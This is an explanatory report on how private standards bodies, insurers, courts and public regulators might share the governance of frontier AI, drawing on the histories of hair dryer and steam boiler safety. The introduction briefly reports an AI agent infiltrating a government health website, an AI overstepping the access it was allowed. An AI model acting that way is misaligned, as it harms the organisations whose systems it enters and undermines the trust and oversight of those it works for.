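# Private and public institutions in the governance of advanced AI, and what the record of standards bodies shows

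## The question, and the jobs that any system of technology governance must do

Technology governance is the collection of rules, checks and penalties that limit the harm a product can do. Governments do part of this work, and private bodies do much of the rest. Engineering societies write technical rules, laboratories test products for a fee, and insurers decide what they will cover. The split between public and private varies widely by industry. It is not yet settled for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

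The question is who should write the safety rules for companies that develop advanced AI, who should check that the companies follow them, and who should be able to punish breaches. This question became urgent in 2026. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks through software with little supervision) infiltrated an Australian government health website, and in November the Australian government announced plans for binding rules and a regulator to enforce them (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers also wanted common rules, and OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

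### Five jobs and a hair dryer

Governance covers at least five jobs: writing rules, testing products against them, auditing the firms that make the products, punishing breaches, and compensating people who get hurt. These jobs require different skills and powers. For example, a laboratory can measure a leaking current but cannot fine anybody, while a court can make a company pay, but usually only after someone has been injured. People often misunderstand one another when they argue about governance because one side means writing rules and the other means punishing breaches.

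Hand-held hair dryers make a good worked example because one document, the *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), records most of the story, including a count of deaths. It was published by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household goods. A hair dryer blows air over bare electrified wires. If it falls into a bath while plugged in, current can flow through the water and the person, even if the dryer is switched off.

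Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organisation that tests products and publishes standards, wrote the rule. From October 1987, its revised appliance standard, UL 859, required a hair dryer to protect the user if it fell into water while switched off, and from January 1991 if it fell in while switched on. Manufacturers complied by building into the plug a circuit interrupter that cuts the power within a fraction of a second. UL did not act entirely on its own initiative. CPSC says its recommendations played a substantial part in the change, though it is not a neutral source on its own success.

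Private laboratories did the testing, including UL, which wrote the standard, and its rival Intertek. Around 2010, UL's directory listed 16 suppliers as meeting UL 859, and Intertek's listed another 42. The three largest suppliers, with about 92 percent of sales, were all on the lists. From this, CPSC estimated that more than 95 percent of the dryers on sale complied.

Auditing the firm is a different job from testing the dryer. A laboratory report covers only the samples it received, and a buyer may also want to know whether the factory will still fit the right plug next year. An auditor checks this by reviewing the firm's records and procedures, for instance against ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management.

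The regulator, CPSC, was responsible for punishment. Between 1991 and 2010 there were 30 recalls of dryers without the protective plug. In 2011 CPSC made a rule that any hand-held dryer without the protection described in UL's standards counts as a "substantial product hazard", which allows it to order repair, replacement or refund. CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains that customs must also turn such a dryer away at the border. The rule does not require makers to test or certify anything.

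Compensating the family of someone who has died is a separate job, and it belongs to the courts. The published verdict in *Kenneth Aaron Shinedling et al v. Sunbeam Products Inc et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, is one example of how a court approaches this, though it involved an electric heater rather than a dryer. In 2015 the jury found that the heater had failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, but that the risks of the design did not outweigh the benefits. Neither finding was about whether the heater met a private standard.

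How well did the arrangement work? CPSC counted these electrocutions from hair dryers in water:

| Period | What UL 859 required | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | No immersion protection | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | Protection when switched off | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | Protection when off or on | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | The same, with most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

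This is a before-and-after count, so it cannot separate the effect of the plug from that of other improvements in household wiring. But deaths fell each time the standard tightened, and again as the old dryers wore out. Nearly all of the fall came before the federal rule of 2011. The private standard was not solely responsible, because the public regulator was pressing UL for changes and recalling dryers well before it had a rule of its own.

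### Checking, and checking the checkers

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines conformity assessment as any way of demonstrating that a product, a firm or a person meets stated requirements. It includes testing, inspection and audit, as well as certification, in which an independent body states in writing that the requirements are met.

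The choice of assessor matters most. NIST distinguishes a first party (usually the maker), a second party (usually the buyer) and a third party, who is independent of both. Carnahan and Phelps say that a maker's own declaration suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where penalties and recalls can deal with a bad product afterwards. Third-party assessment costs more, but the assessor should be harder to pressure.

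That last claim depends on the third party being competent and independent, so there is a further layer called accreditation, the formal recognition that an assessor is fit to assess. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, recognises private laboratories to test products for workplaces and continues to audit them. Carnahan and Phelps explain that an accreditation body attests to its own compliance with the international standard for accreditation bodies. Review by staff of similar organisations can add some confidence. The top layer is therefore either a government or a private organisation that vouches for itself, perhaps with its peers' approval.

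### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes its voting rules, and its procedure is fairly typical. Someone proposes a new standard, and the national bodies that take part in the relevant committee have three months to vote. The proposal needs a simple majority, and at least five of these bodies must actively support it and nominate experts. The experts form a working group and draft the text as individuals, not as national representatives. The committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus. Then every ISO member gets three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final two-month yes-or-no ballot uses the same thresholds.

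LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes how the Laser Institute of America makes its laser safety standards, notes that a committee can approve a text by consensus even when some members vote against it. Anyone with an unresolved objection may appeal, ultimately to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but only on procedure. Because ANSI approves the process behind an American National Standard but not its content, a buyer can infer from that label that the committee followed fair procedures, but not that the requirements are strict enough.

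Standards bodies differ in how much say they give outsiders. According to the AI Standards Hub, ISO and the British Standards Institution (BSI) publish drafts for public comment, while other bodies show them only to members or to a selected group.

Standards usually need revising after publication, because products change. The edition of UL 859 in the 2011 hair dryer rule dated from 2002 and included revisions up to 2010. How often a standard needs revising depends partly on how it is written. Carnahan and Phelps contrast a performance standard, which sets the pressure a water pipe must withstand, with a design standard, which prescribes copper of a certain gauge. They recommend performance standards where possible, because these leave engineers free to find a better way. UL's requirement for protection against shock in water worked this way, and makers met it with three different types of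 interrupter.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Some standards need no enforcement. A railway that lays track to its own gauge cannot run other railways' trains, so it has a strong reason to conform. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, based on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards, distinguishes these compatibility standards from standards that limit harm to others. Firms have much less incentive to follow standards that limit harm, because they bear the cost while others get much of the benefit. Something outside the standards body has to push them to comply, and there are four usual candidates.

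Market demand can push firms to have their products certified. In 1990, *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water*, from the regulator CPSC, advised shoppers to look for both the new plug and a recognised laboratory's certification mark. A large buyer can exert more pressure than individual shoppers by refusing to stock goods without a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will carry over easily to AI. Firms in every sector use the same general-purpose models, so no single buyer has as much leverage over a developer as a supermarket chain has over its suppliers.

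An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge more to a firm that ignores the standard, or refuse to cover it. The evidence that this is happening for AI is thin. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that insurers, buyers and investors increasingly want independent evidence about AI products, but the article is about the launch of a certifier's new services.

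Citation in law is the most direct route. A legislature or regulator gives a private text legal effect by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, the hair dryer provision in *Products deemed to be substantial product hazards*, from the online US federal regulations (eCFR), still refers to section 5 of UL 859. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who argue that AI safety researchers should take part in standard-setting, write that in the United States the private standard often comes first and the law adopts it later. They say the European Union commonly passes a law in general terms and then relies on standards bodies to fill in the technical detail.

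Liability is the least predictable of the four. An injured person's lawyer can point to an established standard and ask why the defendant fell short of it, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect safety standards to serve as a minimum for judging AI developers even where no law cites them. But meeting the standard may not be a complete defence. The heater jury was asked about consumers' expectations and the balance of risk and benefit, and a product could pass every test in a private standard and still do badly on those.

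### What each side is good at, and what goes wrong

One argument for private bodies is expertise. The people who know how a product fails mostly work for the companies that make it, and a standards committee lets them write that knowledge down together. O'Keefe and colleagues add that private bodies can move faster, because revising a standard involves less legal overhead than revising a regulation. For example, UL required full protection for hair dryers in 1991, while the federal rule took effect in 2011, though Congress only created the power to make it in 2008. Private bodies also raise their own money, partly by selling their standards, often for hundreds of dollars a copy. Their work also crosses borders more easily than a statute does, since ISO publishes standards for the whole world and world trade rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards.

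ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and the experts who spoke to Roberts and Ziosi thought this was too slow for the newest AI systems.

Public bodies have the legal power to compel a firm that would prefer not to join. They also owe duties to people outside the industry, such as a bather who has never heard of UL 859. They answer to elected governments, which voters can remove, whereas nobody outside a private standards body has that power over it.

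The standard worry about private bodies is capture, in which a rule-maker or inspector comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to restrain. This can happen without bribery. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees compared experts paid by large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. The same companies can place staff on several national committees at once, which can give them influence over several votes in an organisation where each country has one. Public agencies can also be captured, but they at least have a formal duty to somebody other than the industry.

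Free-riding is a separate problem. If most firms pay for safety and the public comes to trust the product, a firm that doesn't pay still benefits from that trust. Something like this happened with hair dryers. In 2002 the CPSC wrote to manufacturers and importers because some firms were selling dryers without the protective plug and describing them as for professional use only, although ordinary shoppers could buy them. A private body can expel a free-rider or withhold its mark, but that achieves very little if the firm never wanted the mark.

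The usual complaints about public bodies are that they are slow, lack expertise and face political pressure. A regulator may lose its best engineers to the industry because it pays less. Its budget and leadership depend on politicians, who may want a popular product on the market or a tough response the week after an accident. Public comment periods and judicial review protect people from careless rules, but they are also a major reason rules take years.

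### From self-regulation to direct regulation

Few real systems are wholly private or wholly public, and it helps to mark four points on a scale between them.

Under pure self-regulation, at one end of the range, an industry writes its own rules and no government supervises the result. The Dumfries House Principles for AI, described in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), are an example. Executives from the largest developers came to Buckingham Palace in December to launch them. The principles are voluntary and call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Their backers did not design them as the basis of a future regulatory system.

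Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body still makes rules for its members and disciplines them, but a public authority supervises it and can reject its rules or overturn its decisions. American stockbrokers work under this system, which is the model for the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring.

In delegation, a government that has a duty to check something assigns part of the checking to private parties. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires certification of radio transmitters and approves private firms to certify them. These firms must also retest samples of certified products and report to the Commission every year. They exercise the government's authority, unlike an industry body under supervised self-regulation, which acts for its members while the government oversees it.

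At the far end is direct regulation, in which public officials write the rules, check compliance and impose penalties. For example, US Department of Agriculture inspectors examine meat and poultry themselves. Australia's plan for frontier AI is close to this model, with a dedicated public regulator and what the government calls "significant penalties", although Piper Alderman notes that there is no draft legislation yet.

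Each of the five jobs has its own place on this scale, so a single product can sit at several points. For hair dryers, a private body wrote the technical requirement and competing private laboratories tested products against it. A federal agency gave the requirement legal force and removed offending products from sale, and the courts handled compensation.

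## What AI governance researchers propose

Researchers have proposed at least six ways to divide the governance of frontier AI between private and public institutions. At one end of the range, private bodies write voluntary standards and the government mostly observes. At the other, a company needs a public regulator's approval before it begins a training run, the months-long computation that produces a new model.

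All six depend on technical work. A regulator that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs a test for it, and enforcing a treaty that limits very large training runs requires a way to detect them. The analysis and tools for these tasks are called technical AI governance, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes the field's unsolved problems. Legal scholars and policy institutes debate which institutions should use the tools and with what authority, while an industry association and a group of government institutes already do some of the work.

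The industry association is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Its home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping companies, governments and academics share information. The Forum publishes technical reports, including one on frontier capability assessments, which test whether a model can do things that would endanger the public, such as help develop chemical or nuclear weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks.

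Roberts and Ziosi observe that documents like these often work as standards in practice, even though no formal standards body approved them. But nobody has to follow them. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, every major developer except xAI belongs to the Forum, but the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It can advise its members on good practice, but it has no legal power to make them follow the advice or to make other companies join.

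The government institutes began in 2023 with a British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. The United States followed that November with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop where experts suggested that such institutes could test models, develop standards and coordinate outside assessors. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the institutes generally lack direct regulatory power.

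### Private standards as the least bad option

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as the best of several flawed options. They argue that somebody will end up writing detailed specifications for AI, because auditors need something to audit against, courts need a benchmark for carelessness, and a firm that builds on another firm's model needs to know what it is getting. The open question is who writes them. Every candidate has faults, and Mueller and Yoo think it is a mistake to reject one for falling short of an ideal that no institution could meet.

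Mueller and Yoo then argue that governments write such specifications badly. A binding rule that turns out to be wrong stays binding until the regulator changes it. One of their examples is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government scheme that would have given law enforcement access to encrypted communications. A researcher found serious security flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government dropped it within a few years. A regulator could instead write a performance standard, but they doubt that this suits AI, because its risks are harder to measure than emissions from a chimney.

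Private standards can compete, and firms can adopt whichever works best. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies can also draw on engineers whom a government would struggle to hire, since a new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 in industry. The government keeps a supporting role, penalising firms that falsely claim to follow a standard and stopping large firms from using standards to shut out rivals.

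Wi-Fi is a convenient example, though, because it is a compatibility standard. Mueller and Yoo accept that firms have less reason to adopt a standard for, say, reducing bias, and that firms may choose whichever standards body lets them write the weakest rules.

Their main reply is that firms will behave because they fear worse consequences if they don't. If private rules fail, the government can impose its own, and it can maintain this threat by monitoring the industry. Courts can already hold a careless developer liable for injuries. A company that chose a lax standard over a strict one with broad public support would also risk a backlash.

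The strength of this reply depends on how credible the threat of binding law is. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from the AI policy non-profit Fathom, raises the possibility that self-regulation reduces political support for binding law because it looks like accountability. Private standards would then weaken the pressure that keeps them rigorous. Mueller and Yoo also compare private standards mostly with traditional regulation and largely leave out systems that mix the two, which is a big omission because most of the rival proposals are mixed.

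### Dividing the work by how settled the problem is

Roberts and Ziosi propose a smaller role for standards bodies. Their interviews focused on fairness in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Engineers have well-researched methods for reducing bias in programs that accept or reject job applicants. But experts have not agreed on what a fair language model would look like, because these models write free text for a huge range of uses and their developers update them often. Standards bodies work by consensus, so they will struggle to publish a standard on a question like this.

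Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should limit themselves to writing higher-level standards for "trailing-edge" problems, which are already fairly well understood. They propose that newer organisations handle "leading-edge" problems by writing what they call technical specifications. For example, a standard might require a developer to test its model for dangerous behaviour before release, and the specification would define which test to run. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), already produces this kind of material.

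The proposal draws on Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's theory of regulatory intermediaries, which involves three parties: a regulator, the company whose behaviour it wants to change, and an intermediary that spells out the rules or monitors compliance. For hair dryers, UL was the intermediary between the CPSC and the manufacturers. An intermediary can offer expertise or access that an agency lacks, but it may also come to favour the company, especially if the company pays its fees. Roberts and Ziosi in effect propose two intermediaries in a row. A government relies on a standards body to fill in the details of the law, and the standards body relies on a faster organisation to fill in the details of the standard.

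ISO already has faster routes to a standard: a fast-track procedure, and a process for approving specifications submitted by outside organisations. Roberts and Ziosi argue that these routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes capture easier. Their own plan also carries a risk of capture, because several of the faster organisations it relies on are industry consortia. Government institutes would write some of the specifications, which should help, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak links with the formal standards bodies.

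Developers' involvement in the faster organisations also supports the plan. Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, took part in these newer bodies and were largely absent from formal standards work. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that a single case about fairness represents every risk. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise internationally because countries disagree about what it requires. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain.

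### Government institutes as standard-setters

The institutes could help write standards as well as supply tests for those written by others. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that they are well placed to do this because they combine technical staff with a public mandate and already work with one another across borders. They also don't depend on income from selling standards, as ISO partly does, so they could publish theirs for free.

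Fort compares three groups of countries that might agree on standards. The first is the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety. The second adds China, and the third is the existing AI committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Fort rates each group on how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely people would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it would have.

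| Who agrees the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) |

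These ratings are Fort's own judgements, but the trade-off is plausible. A small group of allies can move quickly, but countries outside it, especially China, may refuse to recognise the result. Fort proposes running all three tracks at once, with the institutes taking part in each. The allies could write a standard first and submit it to ISO later, and other countries might copy it in the meantime.

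Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, which depends on politicians. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the institutes' work on standards ranges from light-touch procedures in Japan and the United States to standards that feed into regulation in the EU. Outside the EU, then, an institute's standard would probably remain voluntary until a law cited it.

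### A market in regulators

Another group of researchers would keep regulation compulsory but let companies choose their regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) contains an early version of the idea, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, develops it. They argue that public agencies cannot match the speed, complexity and global reach of AI, and that a market could attract the money and talent these agencies lack. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can deliver them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

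This differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what counts as success. The idea has some unexpected support. Hadfield and Clark note that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, endorsed a market in AI testing companies.

Competition for clients could make licensed regulators more lenient. Suppose one regulator requires eight weeks of testing before a release and another requires two. A developer that wants to release before its rivals will be tempted to choose the second. The stricter regulator then loses fees and has to cut its own tests or close. Nobody has broken a rule, because both regulators hold licences and say that their clients meet the government's target.

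The government is supposed to prevent this by checking outcomes and withdrawing licences. That could work well for frequent, visible outcomes, such as how often a system wrongly rejects loan applications, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the target is at most a 0.1 percent chance per year that any of a regulator's clients causes a serious accident, and a lenient regulator lets the risk rise to 1 percent. Its clients would still have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a serious accident, compared with 99 percent under a regulator that met the target. After a decade, both regulators would probably have no serious accidents on record, and the lenient one would be cheaper.

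A government could inspect the private regulators' methods instead of waiting for accidents. But it would then need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and the market was created because such people are scarce. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances. A critic in The Dispatch objects that private regulation moves the important decisions away from the courts, leaving them as little more than a threat that pushes developers towards private overseers.

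### Self-regulation because the agencies are weak

Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, argues from American constitutional politics that industry self-regulation will be one of the main ways of governing AI in the United States in the near term. Congress is slow and divided. Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and companies can challenge rules more easily and have stronger protections when an agency tries to punish them. AI policy changes with each president, and the states are passing conflicting laws. Gavoor's conclusion is partly a forecast, so a reader could accept it without favoring self-regulation.

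Self-regulation can range from a voluntary code to an organisation that writes an enforceable rulebook, audits its members, and can expel them or withdraw a certificate they need to sell their products. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a possible version for AI in which accredited evaluators would test frontier models before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and audit the companies' risk management.

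Antitrust law is the main limit on the idea, according to *Governing AI Without Agencies*. If competing developers agree to hold back a model until it passes certain tests, the agreement may protect the public, but it may also look like a cartel restricting supply. Gavoor therefore recommends transparent procedures and tight limits on the information the companies share. The federal government could encourage membership by tying its purchases to the organisation's benchmarks. Congress could later write the system into law and override conflicting state rules.

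Companies might accept enforceable rules to keep the government from intervening. Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, says this is part of why firms regulate themselves, and Mueller and Yoo rely on the same mechanism. Gavoor's own premises weaken it, however, because a company has less reason to fear a federal regulator that struggles to make its rules stick. The threat may have to come from the states, which are still passing laws.

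Industry self-regulation also raises an objection of principle. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016), a study of existing American self-regulatory organisations, describes private bodies that write binding law for their own industries, with vast power and few constitutional limits. An AI version could let the largest developers write rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals. Partly for this reason, a second article in Lawfare calls the make-up of the governing board perhaps the most consequential design choice. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, answers that government review can keep private expertise from turning into private government. It also proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless it has improved security without becoming a cartel. These safeguards sound sensible, but they need a capable public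 supervisor, and Gavoor's argument began with the weakness of public agencies.

### Public approval before training and release

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes giving most of the power to public authorities. The argument starts from the physical requirements of training a frontier model, which takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips. A regulator would have to watch only five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have just one to three suppliers, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concludes that governments can identify the companies training frontier models and withhold the chips they need.

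Belfield's second premise is that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. By then someone may have stolen it. Belfield therefore argues that checks should begin before training. There is no model to test at that stage, so Belfield uses the planned amount of computation as a rough guide to risk. The threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

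The regime would tighten in stages. At first, a company would tell the government about a planned training run above the threshold. Later it would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches do now. The largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors so that nobody could train a model in secret. Before a model's release, a regulator would review independent test results and could demand more tests or safeguards. A company that refused to take part would be unable to accumulate the chips it needed.

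An international agency would sit above the national regulators, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries apply them. Under a separate agreement, a country without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

Mueller and Yoo criticize the threshold. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation, although some analysts dispute the cost estimates. Newer methods also shift computation from training to answering users' questions, so a rule that counts only training could miss a very capable model. Belfield had already conceded that the threshold is a proxy that governments should revise, and that large improvements in training methods would make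 the whole scheme "much less motivating".

The doubts about public expertise also apply here. European officials spent over a year drafting an AI law on the assumption that each system would serve a single purpose, then had to overhaul the draft when ChatGPT became popular. Belfield proposes borrowing expertise from outside auditors and the government institutes, so even this plan relies on intermediaries. The international part looks harder still. Mueller and Yoo point out that governments have repeatedly failed to agree on privacy and cross-border data, and they see little reason to expect better on AI.

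### Are the tests ready to standardise?

All of these proposals eventually need tests, and researchers disagree about whether AI testing is mature enough to standardise. A good safety test gives the same result in different laboratories and helps predict harm in the real world. Testing a hair dryer in water does both, because engineers can measure the current and know that it can kill. A capability assessment might show that a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but it is much harder to determine how much those answers would help an actual attacker.

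Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature standard can give an illusion of safety, but they also recognise that waiting for better science can expose the public to avoidable harm. NIST took a middle position in its 2024 plan for AI standards, which Fort describes. It listed shared practices for testing and evaluating models as urgent and ready for standardisation, but said that interpretability needed more basic research. NIST's view of interpretability is awkward for Fort's table, which lists interpretability methods as an example for the slowest and least expert of the three groups.

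More recent evidence is less encouraging than NIST's list. Roberts and Ziosi concluded in 2025 that formal standards bodies could not produce enough detail on cutting-edge testing. Some of their interviewees thought that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after issue because the model keeps changing, and that certifying the company might be better. The Frontier Model Forum calls its report on capability assessments a "snapshot" of current practice because the science is moving so quickly. In August 2026 the Cato Institute still assumed that evaluation standards would need regular updates. Most of this evidence is the opinion of people close to the work, and it does not measure how well the tests predict harm, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

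Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) say that firms do not know which AI-related standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. Their report, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, which received funding from Google's charitable arm, cites a collection of more than 1,400 such standards.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of standard as one. One kind requires a company to follow procedures, such as testing its models before release, keeping records, letting outsiders repeat the tests and reporting accidents. It can be written before anyone agrees on a safe score. The other kind sets a pass mark, which is much harder. Roberts and Ziosi's higher-level standards can do without a pass mark for a while, but a regulatory market needs measurable outcomes from the start, because the government has nothing else to hold the private regulators to.

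The regulator Belfield proposes would also need some idea of what is acceptably safe, but it could withhold approval when the evidence is poor. A company with unclear test results would have to wait until it could satisfy the regulator, whereas under voluntary standards it can decide for itself to go ahead.

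## Steam boilers: a private safety code that became law

The United States has governed steam boilers by both public and private means. Congress made the rules for boilers on passenger steamboats, and federal inspectors enforced them. In factories, an insurance company began inspecting boilers in the 1860s, and half a century later a society of engineers wrote a code that the states turned into law.

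A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. It bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what the shell can hold, because the pressure is too high or the metal has weakened. Low water is especially dangerous, since water keeps the metal cool. On early steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries, the pump that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat docked, while the fire kept burning. Most explosions happened at or near a dock.

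### Two federal laws for steamboats

The states acted first, starting with Alabama, which required steamboat inspections in 1826. Several other states followed, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, judges these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within one state.

The federal government paid for research on boiler explosions before it regulated boilers. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then funded the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

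Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law didn't say what they should look for. The inspector's only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection, so he had little reason to be strict. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

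The U.S. Congress passed the second law in 1852. In the eight months before, seven explosions had killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time the government paid the inspectors, and the statute specified the test. Once a year, an inspector had to fill the boiler with cold water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak shell leaks or tears during this test instead of exploding. A standard new high-pressure boiler could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch (psi), which meant a test at 165. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. A passenger steamer that failed to comply could not get its operating papers.

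Steamboat owners on the western rivers themselves pressed for government-paid inspectors and for licensing engineers, who were scarce and often badly trained. They also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* predicted that nobody would enforce the new law.

### What happened to deaths on the rivers

"Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), by the historian John G. Burke, presents this history as the failure of an unregulated system that federal regulation gradually replaced. Langlois and colleagues tested that account against new estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers. The table shows their yearly rates, averaged over three periods.

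| Period | Federal law | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until 1838 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| 1839–1852 | Act of 1838 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860 | Act of 1852 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Boilers were already getting safer before the first Act in 1838. Both laws appear to have worked if this trend is ignored, but when Langlois and colleagues allowed for it, only the second had a detectable effect. Their estimate, which also allows for the age of the fleet and crowding on board, implies about 65 percent fewer explosions per person-mile after 1852.

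They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 Act. The projection for 1853 was 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles, and the actual figure was 0.22. By 1860 the projection had fallen to 0.37, against an actual 0.22. On these numbers the Act saved many lives early on, but the gap was closing, and ordinary engineering progress might have brought much of the same improvement a decade later.

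Some of the safety improvement credited to the Act may also be due to the "doctor", a separately driven pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. Many boats installed one in the years just before 1852. The Act required an ample supply of water whether or not the vessel was moving, so it may have pushed the remaining owners to follow, but the data cannot separate the Act's effect from the pump's. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research did more for safety than federal rules, but their statistics don't test this, and the sharp drop after 1852 is hard to reconcile with it.

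Public inspectors made mistakes too. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how the Treasury promoted a patented safety guard that failed in use and had disappeared by the early 1860s. The figures also stop in 1860, five years before the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,800 people, many of them Union soldiers going home from the Civil War.

### An insurer that inspected

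The 1852 Act did not cover factories, where steam engines were becoming more common. Ordinary insurance did little to protect the public either. A document on steamboat safety printed by the U.S. Congress had pointed out that insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public". An insured owner even had less reason to be careful.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, tried to fix this by selling insurance and inspection together. According to the company, its founders saw the insurance as both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good. Hartford had to pay for the damage if a boiler its inspector had passed exploded, whereas an inspector under the 1838 Act collected $5 and lost nothing if the boiler failed.

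Hartford's inspections were fairly thorough. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that in one early month the company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside, and tested 18 under hydraulic pressure. The company claims that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design and maintenance. This is its own account, but an insurer can press boiler owners to meet its specifications by refusing cover.

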